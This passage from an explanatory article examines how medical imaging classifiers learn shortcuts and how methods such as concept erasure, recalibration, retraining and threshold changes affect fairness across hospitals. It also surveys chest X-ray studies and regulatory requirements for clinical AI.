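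The main drawback of conditional matching is that it can erase differences in disease that the label doesn't record. Suppose most diseased patients at hospital A have large effusions and most at hospital B have small ones. Both groups have the label "effusion", so conditional matching requires their features to have the same distribution. The network then has to represent some large effusions at A the same way as small ones at B, so a given score no longer means the same severity at both hospitals. Conditional matching can also equalise error rates by making the model worse for the group it had served best.

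The property to impose on a model therefore depends on how the data arose. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) uses causal diagrams to argue that a method suited to one causal structure may perform poorly on another.

### Retraining the last layer

A hospital that has already trained a model can try to make it ignore a shortcut by retraining only the last layer. This method, also called deep feature reweighting, keeps the backbone frozen and fits a new prediction layer on a small set of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the disease. It assumes that the backbone has learned the real signs of the disease as well as the shortcut, and that only the last layer's weights on them are wrong.

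The assumption is sometimes right, but the correction can be weak. On chest X-rays in which drains were linked to collapsed lungs, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* reports that last-layer retraining raised AUROC from 0.23 to 0.45 on cases that contradict the shortcut. At 0.45, the network still gives the higher score to the wrong image in slightly more than half of the pairs that compare a collapsed lung with a lung that isn't collapsed. The small balanced set may be part of the problem, because results varied a lot between runs.

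Developers can retrain more of a foundation model than its last layer, but it is hard to say in advance how much they should retrain. Phuntsho and colleagues found 473 studies with controlled comparisons, and neither frozen models nor partly or fully retrained ones were consistently better.

### Erasing an attribute from the features

Erasure changes the features instead of the weights. The standard method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), replaces each patient's features x with

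x − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (x − μ).

Here μ is the average of the features and Σ is their covariance matrix. The formula has a simple interpretation.

1. Subtract the average and rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal spread.
2. Find the direction that separates patients with the attribute from those without it. P picks out the part of the features that lies along this direction.
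3. Undo the rescaling and subtract that part from the original features.

Afterwards, patients with and without the attribute have the same average features, so no linear classifier trained on those features can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the formula and, as the glaucoma experiments showed, only against linear classifiers.

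LEACE is an unconditional method, so it has the same weakness as unconditional matching. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that if the disease and the attribute are associated, LEACE must either destroy the linear signal for the disease or leave the attribute readable among patients with the same diagnosis.

For example, suppose half the patients have a collapsed lung, and drains are present in 75% of those patients and 25% of the others. A score averages 1 in patients with a collapsed lung and 0 in the rest, whether or not they have a drain. The average score is then 0.75 in patients with drains and 0.25 in those without. Erasure has to make these two averages equal. If the score must still separate patients with a collapsed lung from the rest by 1, erasure has to subtract 0.5 from the score of every patient with a drain.

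| | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.5 | 1 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.5 | 0 |

The drain did not affect the original score, but it counts as evidence against a collapsed lung in the corrected one. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can also infer from the corrected score whether the patient has a drain.

He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with three foundation models. They were concerned about privacy because hospitals increasingly share features instead of images, and a drain detected from those features reveals past treatment. After erasure, a classifier that wasn't given the diagnosis predicted drains less well than the diagnosis alone did, so an ordinary audit would have found nothing wrong. But drains were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

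Their alternative removes the directions that separate patients with and without drains within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had lost, and it made drains about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as LEACE did. To fit it, the hospital has to know each patient's diagnosis and whether they have a drain, but it doesn't need this information for new patients.

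### A shortcut as a calibration fault

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* proposes correcting the model's scores without changing its features. Standard training tends to calibrate a model to the prevalence in each group it can recognise. In the two-hospital example, this produced scores of 63% at hospital A and 11% at hospital B, which were correct at those hospitals but misleading at hospital C.

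Calibration within each group conflicts with equalized odds. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved this, and the central step is short. Let a be the average score among diseased patients, b the average among healthy ones and π the prevalence. If a model is calibrated, its scores in a group add up to the number of people who are ill, so

πa + (1 − π)b = π, which gives b/(1 − a) = π/(1 − π).

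If diseased patients have the same average score at both hospitals, and healthy patients do too, the left-hand side is the same at both. But the right-hand side is 30/70 at A and 3/97 at B. Both requirements can be met only if the hospitals have equal prevalence or the model is perfect, with a = 1 and b = 0. In the example, calibrated scores for diseased patients average 52% at A and 9% at B.

This conflict concerns the model's scores, but a hospital can still equalise the error rates of its decisions. With a threshold of 50% at A and 5% at B, the model flags everyone who has the finding, including 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones at both. A flag would still mean different things to doctors at A and B, because 63% of flagged patients are ill at A and only 11% at B.

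The proposal resolves the conflict by calibrating every group to the same artificial prevalence, π*. A score r from a group with prevalence π becomes

r* = (π*/π) r / [(π*/π) r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) (1 − r)].

With π* = 50%, the scores for patients with the finding, 63% at A and 11% at B, both become 80%. Scores for patients without the finding become 20% at both A and B. The corrected score depends only on the finding, whose likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

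Applying the formula in the other direction adapts the score to a new hospital. Hospital C has A's scanner and B's prevalence of 3%. The model's score there is 63%. Converting it to 80%, and then to C's prevalence, gives the correct 11%.

The researchers fit one correction curve for patients with the shortcut and another for those without it, weighting the images as if disease were equally common in both groups. They also tested a version that acts during training. It penalises differences between the two groups' average scores, calculated separately for diseased and healthy patients.

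The table shows the effect of the correction after training. Cases with an untreated collapsed lung, or with a drain but no collapsed lung, contradict the shortcut, and all other cases fit it.

| Model and data | Fit the shortcut, before → after (AUROC) | Contradict it, before → after (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.73 |
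| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |

The correction to the DenseNet on CheXpert did not change any of the network's weights, so the network must have already learned real signs of a collapsed lung, which the drain had outweighed in the final score. The improvement came with worse performance on cases that fit the shortcut, as one would expect if the drain had been inflating their scores.

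After the correction, the two foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, did better on cases that contradict the shortcut than on those that fit it. The correction may have gone too far, so that a drain counted as evidence against a collapsed lung. Untreated collapsed lungs may also be easier to see, since a drain helps the lung expand again.

Each test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and collapsed lung. An AUROC of 0.73 based on 25 patients of each kind has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14. The rise from 0.23 is too large to be chance, but many of the differences between methods could be. The researchers repeated training ten times, but this does not reduce the uncertainty from testing on so few patients.

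The hospital must also know which shortcut group each new patient belongs to. For a drain, it needs a record of the treatment or a reliable drain detector. For a scanner, the correction must be based on the machine that took the image. If hospital C assigned its images to B's group because its patients resembled B's, the correction would change the 63% to 98% instead of 80%.

Recalibration cannot teach a network to recognize signs of disease it never learned. It applies the same curve to everyone in a group, so it barely changes how patients in that group are ranked. In the pneumonia experiments, the networks trained on the most uneven data seemed to have learned less about the lungs, which no correction of their scores would fix.

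### Adapting the shortcut to each hospital

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* argues against discarding unstable features. A stain colour associated with tumour at one hospital and normal tissue at another is still useful at both, if the model can learn which association applies. The paper's method, Stable Feature Boosting, tries to learn this without any diagnoses from the new hospital.

1. Train one classifier on stable features, whose relationship with the diagnosis is the same at every training hospital.
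2. Use it to assign provisional labels to images from the new hospital.
3. Train a second classifier to predict those labels from the unstable features.
4. Correct its output for errors in the provisional labels, then combine the two classifiers.

Suppose the provisional labels are right for 75% of tumour patches and 75% of normal ones, and 65% of the pale patches at a new hospital are labelled tumour. If t is the true share of tumour among pale patches, then 0.75t + 0.25(1 − t) = 0.65, so t is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the stable classifier gives a pale patch a 75% chance of being tumour, that is odds of 3 to 1. When tumour and normal patches are equally common, the two odds multiply to 12 to 1, or a 92% chance of tumour.

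Stable Feature Boosting scored 88.1% on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label better than shape did in training but was misleading in the test. Standard training scored 27.9%, IRM 69.7%, and a network trained on labelled test data 89.9%. On Camelyon17, Stable Feature Boosting had no clear advantage over the other methods.

The theory requires the stable and unstable features to be independent among patients with the same diagnosis. This condition can fail, for example, if sicker patients have larger effusions and are also more often scanned with portable machines. The stable classifier also has to be calibrated at the new hospital. Even the real finding in the two-hospital example is not stable in the required sense, because the probability of disease given that finding depends on prevalence.

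## Does a correction made at one hospital hold at the next?

Training methods meant to keep a model from using age, race or sex can nearly close a fairness gap on new patients from the training hospital. At other hospitals the gap often returns, and in some cases the models that were fairer at the training hospital are less fair elsewhere. AUROC transfers between hospitals much more reliably than fairness does, so a stable AUROC at a new hospital is little evidence that the model is still fair there.

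### 3,456 models trained on one hospital's X-rays

Most of the evidence comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. A team at MIT and Emory University trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray collection from a single Boston hospital, and tested them on that collection and five others. Each network predicted effusion, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or "no finding".

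The team paired each of these four labels with four patient attributes: age, sex, race, and sex combined with race. For each pair, they used six training methods, each with 12 settings and three random seeds, for a total of 3,456 models (4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3). The methods were standard training, resampling, Group DRO (which focuses on the group on which the model currently performs worst), two versions of DANN (which trains the network to remove information about the attribute from its features), and a method that averages the network's weights during training and ignores patient groups.

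The fairness gap is the difference between patient groups in the rate of missed disease. For the "no finding" label, missed disease means that the network classified an ill patient as healthy. Among the best networks with standard training, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points.

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for collapsed lung and sex. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so could anything else that varied between the training settings and affected both encoding and errors. Differences in prevalence don't fully explain the gaps, because when the team balanced the test set by age, race and disease, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

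The corrections worked on new patients from the Boston hospital. With standard training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between age groups. Group DRO and DANN produced models that closed this gap, with an AUROC similar to that of standard training.

The corrected models were worse in ways AUROC does not measure. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with correlations from −0.45 (sex and race) to −0.85 (age). Some trade-off between the two is unavoidable when prevalence differs between groups. Fairer models also had lower average precision, which summarises the share of positive results that are correct across all thresholds.

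The team repeated the in-distribution tests on skin and eye images. In the skin images, the gaps were under 2 points, so there was little to correct. In the eye images, the gap in the rate of missed retinopathy (damage to the retina) was 3 points between the sexes but 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. Corrections narrowed these gaps with little loss of AUROC. The evidence on whether corrections hold at a new hospital comes only from chest X-rays.

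### Fairer in Boston, less fair elsewhere

The five outside collections were CheXpert, the NIH dataset, SIIM-ACR, PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC on these images too.

Fairness transferred much less consistently. For each of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, the team calculated the correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another three. It ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for collapsed lung with sex and race combined. In that last case, a developer who picked the fairest model in Boston would tend to get one of the less fair models elsewhere. CheXpert is the only outside collection that records race, so the results involving race depend on one other hospital.

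A negative correlation can arise when a model closes the gap at its training hospital through an adjustment that works only there. Suppose a model flags everyone with a score above 50. Among men with an effusion, scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so the model misses 16% of these men. Women at this hospital tend to have smaller effusions, so their scores average 55 with the same standard deviation, and the model misses 31% of them. Training then closes the gap by making the network identify women and add 5 points to their scores.

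At the next hospital, women's effusions are as large as men's. Women with an effusion have an average adjusted score of 65, so the model misses 7% of them and 16% of men with an effusion. Without the adjustment, it would have missed 16% of both groups, so the correction created the gap of 9 percentage points.

### How a gap of about zero became 3.2 points

The MIT and Emory team split the gap at a new hospital into parts. For women and men, their formula amounts to

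new gap = home gap + (rise in women's error rate) − (rise in men's error rate).

They applied it to a network with standard training that learned "no finding" from CheXpert and then moved to MIMIC-CXR. At Stanford, the shares of ill women and ill men whom it classified as healthy differed by only 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. In Boston, the share rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so the new gap was

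0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points.

(The published home gap has a minus sign, but the figures add up to 3.2 only if women had the slightly higher rate at Stanford.)

The network's performance fell for both sexes, but nearly five times as much for women as for men. The gap at Stanford was only 0.1 points, so more work on fairness there could have removed no more than that. Across the other labels and attributes, the unequal effect of the move also accounted for a significant part of the gap at the new hospital.

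The formula is true by definition, so it shows which group the move harmed more but not why. The decision threshold could be part of the explanation. The team chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score on each dataset. About 40% of MIMIC-CXR images are labelled "no finding", compared with 10% in CheXpert, and a higher share tends to favour a looser threshold for that label. A looser threshold would wrongly clear more ill patients of both sexes, and more women than men if more of the women's scores lay near it.

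### Why the model that encodes least did better

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. The team compared eight ways of choosing a model based on the training hospital's data. They kept only models whose AUROC was within 5% of the best standard model's. They then measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was at another hospital than the smallest gap any of the models achieved there.

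The results are averages over 42 settings. CheXpert supplied 16, one for each pairing of four labels with four attributes. The NIH, PadChest and VinDr-CXR collections do not record race, so they supplied eight each. SIIM-ACR, which covers only collapsed lungs, supplied two.

Choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital worked less well elsewhere than choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's demographic group. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest excess gap on average. The p-values are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they greatly overstate the certainty because the tests compare 1,000 resampled versions of the same results. The 42 settings also share models and patients, and only eight of them involve race.

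The effusion example suggests why models that encode less demographic information might transfer better. A network can add 5 points to women's scores only if its features distinguish women from men. A network that can't do this would still have a gap of 15 points at the home hospital, because women there have smaller effusions, but it would have no gap at the next hospital. Someone choosing the network with the smallest gap at the home hospital would reject it.

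Encoding little demographic information does not protect a model if the disease looks different in one group at the new hospital, or if that hospital takes poorer images of one group. It also helps only on average, so the hospital still has to test the model it receives.

### What equal error rates can cost

Later work has questioned whether developers should try to remove demographic information at all. Parikh and colleagues tested this on CheXpert with models that detect fluid in the lungs (oedema) and enlarged hearts. They removed from the data half of the women with each condition, which widened the difference in prevalence between the sexes. They then compared standard training with training that matched men's and women's features, either overall or among patients with the same diagnosis.

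| Condition and method | AUROC | Sex identified from the features (AUROC) | Equalized-odds gap | Gap in the share of positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema, standard training | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Oedema, matched overall | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Oedema, matched by diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Enlarged heart, standard training | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
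| Enlarged heart, matched overall | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Enlarged heart, matched by diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Matching by diagnosis almost removed the equalized-odds gap. Parikh and colleagues advise against matching overall when prevalence differs, and it widened the gap on most of their non-medical data, but it still halved the gap on these X-rays. This fits DANN's good results in the Boston study. In both cases, the method hid the attribute only partly, which may be why it did little harm.

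The last column shows that, after matching, the share of positive results that were correct differed more between men and women than before. A doctor who treated every positive result alike would be wrong more often for one sex.

Parikh and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce encoding to the lowest level that still allows accurate and fair prediction, not to zero. In practice, this is close to choosing the model with the least encoding among those with a good AUROC. But all their tests used patients from the same source as the training data, so they do not show whether the improvement would hold at another hospital.

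Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that methods that hide an attribute have fundamental limits when the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. They also tested these methods on several kinds of medical image under changes in the data. They doubt that the methods suit tasks where performance matters, and recommend working out how a dataset is biased before choosing a remedy.

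A correction can also close a gap by making results worse for the group the model served better. In the effusion example, the model could reach a gap of zero at the home hospital by missing 31% of men as well as 31% of women, without helping any women. The MIT and Emory team warn about this and recommend looking at the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

They also accept that a model should rely on a real risk factor as much as its true effect justifies. Race may be linked to disease indirectly, for example through income, and this link can vary between places and over time. A model that relies on race to the right degree at one hospital could therefore rely on it too much or too little at another, even though it did not learn the link from an artefact.

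### Veterans in Boston and former miners in southern Africa

Public X-ray collections are convenient for testing transfer, but few resemble the clinics where a hospital might use a model. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) applied a network trained on MIMIC-CXR to 259,361 X-rays of US veterans. Both groups of patients were in Boston, but the MIMIC-CXR patients were inpatients and the veterans were outpatients.

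| Finding | AUROC, held-out MIMIC-CXR patients | AUROC, veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.894 | 0.920 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.813 | 0.868 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.793 | 0.753 |
| Pneumonia | 0.713 | 0.683 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 0.876 | 0.793 |
| Widened centre of the chest | 0.727 | 0.519 |

Of the 14 labels, only the last two in the table had a statistically significant drop. The held-out MIMIC-CXR group had just 293 patients, so the comparison could easily have missed moderate drops in the others. Still, most of what the network had learned seems to have transferred.

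The labels affected the scores about as much as the change of hospital did. When the researchers used a different program to extract the veterans' diagnoses from the same reports, the same network's AUROC for enlarged hearts on the same images rose from 0.753 to 0.862.

The study can say little about fairness between the sexes, because 93% of the veterans were men.

*The Case for Local AI Development* (Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more difficult transfer, to former gold miners in southern Africa. Many of them have tuberculosis, silicosis (lung scarring caused by silica dust) or both, and the two diseases can look alike on an X-ray. In earlier tests, commercial systems separated diseased lungs from normal ones with AUROCs above 0.90, but the best system scored 0.81 when it had to pick out tuberculosis alone among patients with either or both diseases.

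The harder comparison could explain this drop without a hospital shortcut, because a scarred lung is harder to tell from tuberculosis than a healthy one. But the drop shows that a model can pass an external validation on healthy controls and still do poorly for the patients who need it.

Terespolsky and colleagues then ran a public tuberculosis model on about 2,000 miners' X-rays and an international collection. They plotted the images on a map that places two images close together when the model represents them similarly. The international images separated by diagnosis. The miners' images formed one cluster that mixed people with and without tuberculosis. Images of miners without tuberculosis were closer to the international tuberculosis cases than to the international healthy ones. The model would therefore probably raise many false alarms among miners, although such maps can distort distances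 and the researchers did not measure an error rate.

They also compared three models on another international collection, using maps of the image regions that contributed most to a prediction. Two had almost the same accuracy, 80.1% and 80.2%, but in the example shown, the map highlighted the nodule for only one of them. The third was 95.5% accurate, but its map highlighted a letter "J" in the corner of the image. A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would have picked the third model, although one image per model is weak evidence of what each relies on.

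### Move the threshold, retrain or monitor

The easiest response to a gap between groups at a new hospital is to change the decision threshold, which can work if the model still ranks the patients within each group well. In the effusion example, the corrected model misses 7% of women and 16% of men at the second hospital. Raising the threshold for women from 50 to 55 would increase their miss rate to 16%, equal to the men's. Lowering the threshold for men from 50 to 45 would instead reduce their miss rate to 7%, but cause more false alarms in men.

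Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that many racial gaps are of this kind. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each combination of nine public encoders and 13 findings, and gave each classifier one threshold for all patients. Within MIMIC-CXR, none of the 117 had a significant racial difference in AUROC, but 107 had a significant difference in false alarms. In the median classifier, the racial group with the most false alarms had 12 more per 100 images without the finding than the group with the fewest. In CheXpert, 54 classifiers had a significant difference in false alarms, and the median gap was 6 per 100.

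The sex difference in false alarms also varied between hospitals, even with the same classifiers and thresholds. It was significant for 93 of 117 classifiers in MIMIC-CXR and for none of the 54 tested on the NIH's images. A threshold that is fair to women at one hospital may therefore need changing at another.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the thresholds for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test whether changing the thresholds closes the gaps. A hospital can also set thresholds by race only if it has recorded each patient's race. In MIMIC-CXR, a racial difference in AUROC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, so the classifiers could rank patients noticeably less accurately in some groups without the study detecting it.

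Changing the threshold or recalibrating cannot help when a model no longer ranks patients with a condition above those without it. The network's AUROC for detecting a widened centre of the chest was 0.519 among veterans, barely better than guessing, so no threshold would make it useful. The miners probably need a different model too, because the existing one hardly separates those with tuberculosis from those without.

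Retraining on local images can teach a network signs it never learned, and in Camelyon17-WILDS a single slide from the test hospital was enough to recover much of the lost accuracy. Terespolsky and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning an imported model will be enough for the miners, because local images are scarce and a fine-tuned model can keep its original biases. They argue for developing models locally, with public funding and open code. Local developers could also keep image detail that others discard. In experiments by Terespolsky and colleagues, halving the image resolution lowered accuracy for silicosis by as much as 5% but did not harm tuberculosis detection.

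Their article does not compare a locally developed model with a fine-tuned one on the same patients, so the advantage is unproven. Local data can also contain shortcuts. Most of the miners' X-rays show tuberculosis, because they come from compensation claims. If developers pooled them with international images of mostly healthy people, a network could diagnose tuberculosis by recognising where an image came from, as the early COVID-19 networks did for COVID-19.

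A hospital has to keep checking the model's performance after any change. Among the subgroups Chandrashekar and colleagues examined, performance varied most with the year of the X-ray, so a model that passes its tests when it arrives may not stay accurate. The MIT and Emory team recommend continuously monitoring patient outcomes and the model's performance, both overall and in each group.

Monitoring a gap takes many patients. If a model wrongly clears about 20% of ill patients, a hospital needs about 1,200 ill patients of each sex to measure the difference between women and men with a margin of error of 3.2 points. A small hospital might use the model for years before it could confirm a gap as large as the one that appeared in Boston. The hospital also needs consistent labels, because a change in the program that extracts them from reports could look like a change in the model.

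### What regulators ask for

Regulators ask developers for evidence that a product works and, increasingly, for information about the patients it was tested on, but they do not generally require proof that it is fair at each hospital that buys it. In 2024, the MIT and Emory team noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require external validation of clinical AI and relied on the developer's own assessment.

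The FDA's 2021 principles encourage developers to use representative data. Guidance from 2025 suggests they report demographic data or justify its absence, according to OPEN MINDS's *Half of 24 FDA Cleared Clinical AI or Machine Learning Devices*. FDA guidance is not binding. The agency also lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes with the product, so they can make those changes without a new application. This matters for local retraining, because retraining changes the product that the FDA reviewed.

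There is little published evidence on authorised products. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025, and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial (described in HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices*, 2026). Three had been tested on outcomes such as death or readmission (AuntMinnie, *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). For an earlier set of devices, RAPS (2025) reports that 28.7% of clinical performance studies gave information by sex and 23.2% by age group.

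Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, searched journals for the missing results by demographic group. They found 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on outside patients. Of these studies, 392 gave patient counts by at least one of sex, age or race, but only 77 also gave the product's performance in those groups. Just eight did both for race or ethnicity. Neither recent studies nor studies without company funding were significantly more likely to report such results.

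An overall score leaves room for very poor performance in a group. If S is a product's overall sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it finds) and x is the group's share of the diseased patients, the lowest sensitivity the group could have is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x.

One widely tested chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of patients were women. If women were also 47% of diseased patients, the product could be finding as few as 66% of diseased women. It could be missing every case in a group that makes up 14% of diseased patients. These are worst cases, not estimates, but a hospital can't rule them out without separate results for each group.

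Walston and colleagues stress that FDA authorisation or the European CE mark shows that a product performs its intended task, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. Among 20 products approved in Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found none whose documents gave performance by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital. Three reported results by scanner manufacturer. One system for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE machines and 69% on Canon ones.

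The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further on paper. It classes AI as high-risk when the AI is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment, which covers most diagnostic imaging software. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, take account of the setting where the system will be used, and monitor it after sale. The Act does not set a maximum fairness gap. Its original text applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

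In the United States, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination through decision-support tools in health programmes that receive federal money. It also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or age as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. An X-ray classifier takes only pixels as input, so it is unclear whether that duty covers a model that infers race from the image. Using a separate threshold for each racial group would make race an explicit input.

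*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) reports that US federal requirements are being narrowed, which leaves more of the work to hospitals. Runquist advises hospitals to set up oversight before they deploy a tool, demand transparency from vendors and make disparities visible. The article includes a checklist to use before buying, sample contract clauses, and a reduced version for small hospitals. A hospital could use its contract with a vendor to require results for each patient group and the right to test the model on its own images.
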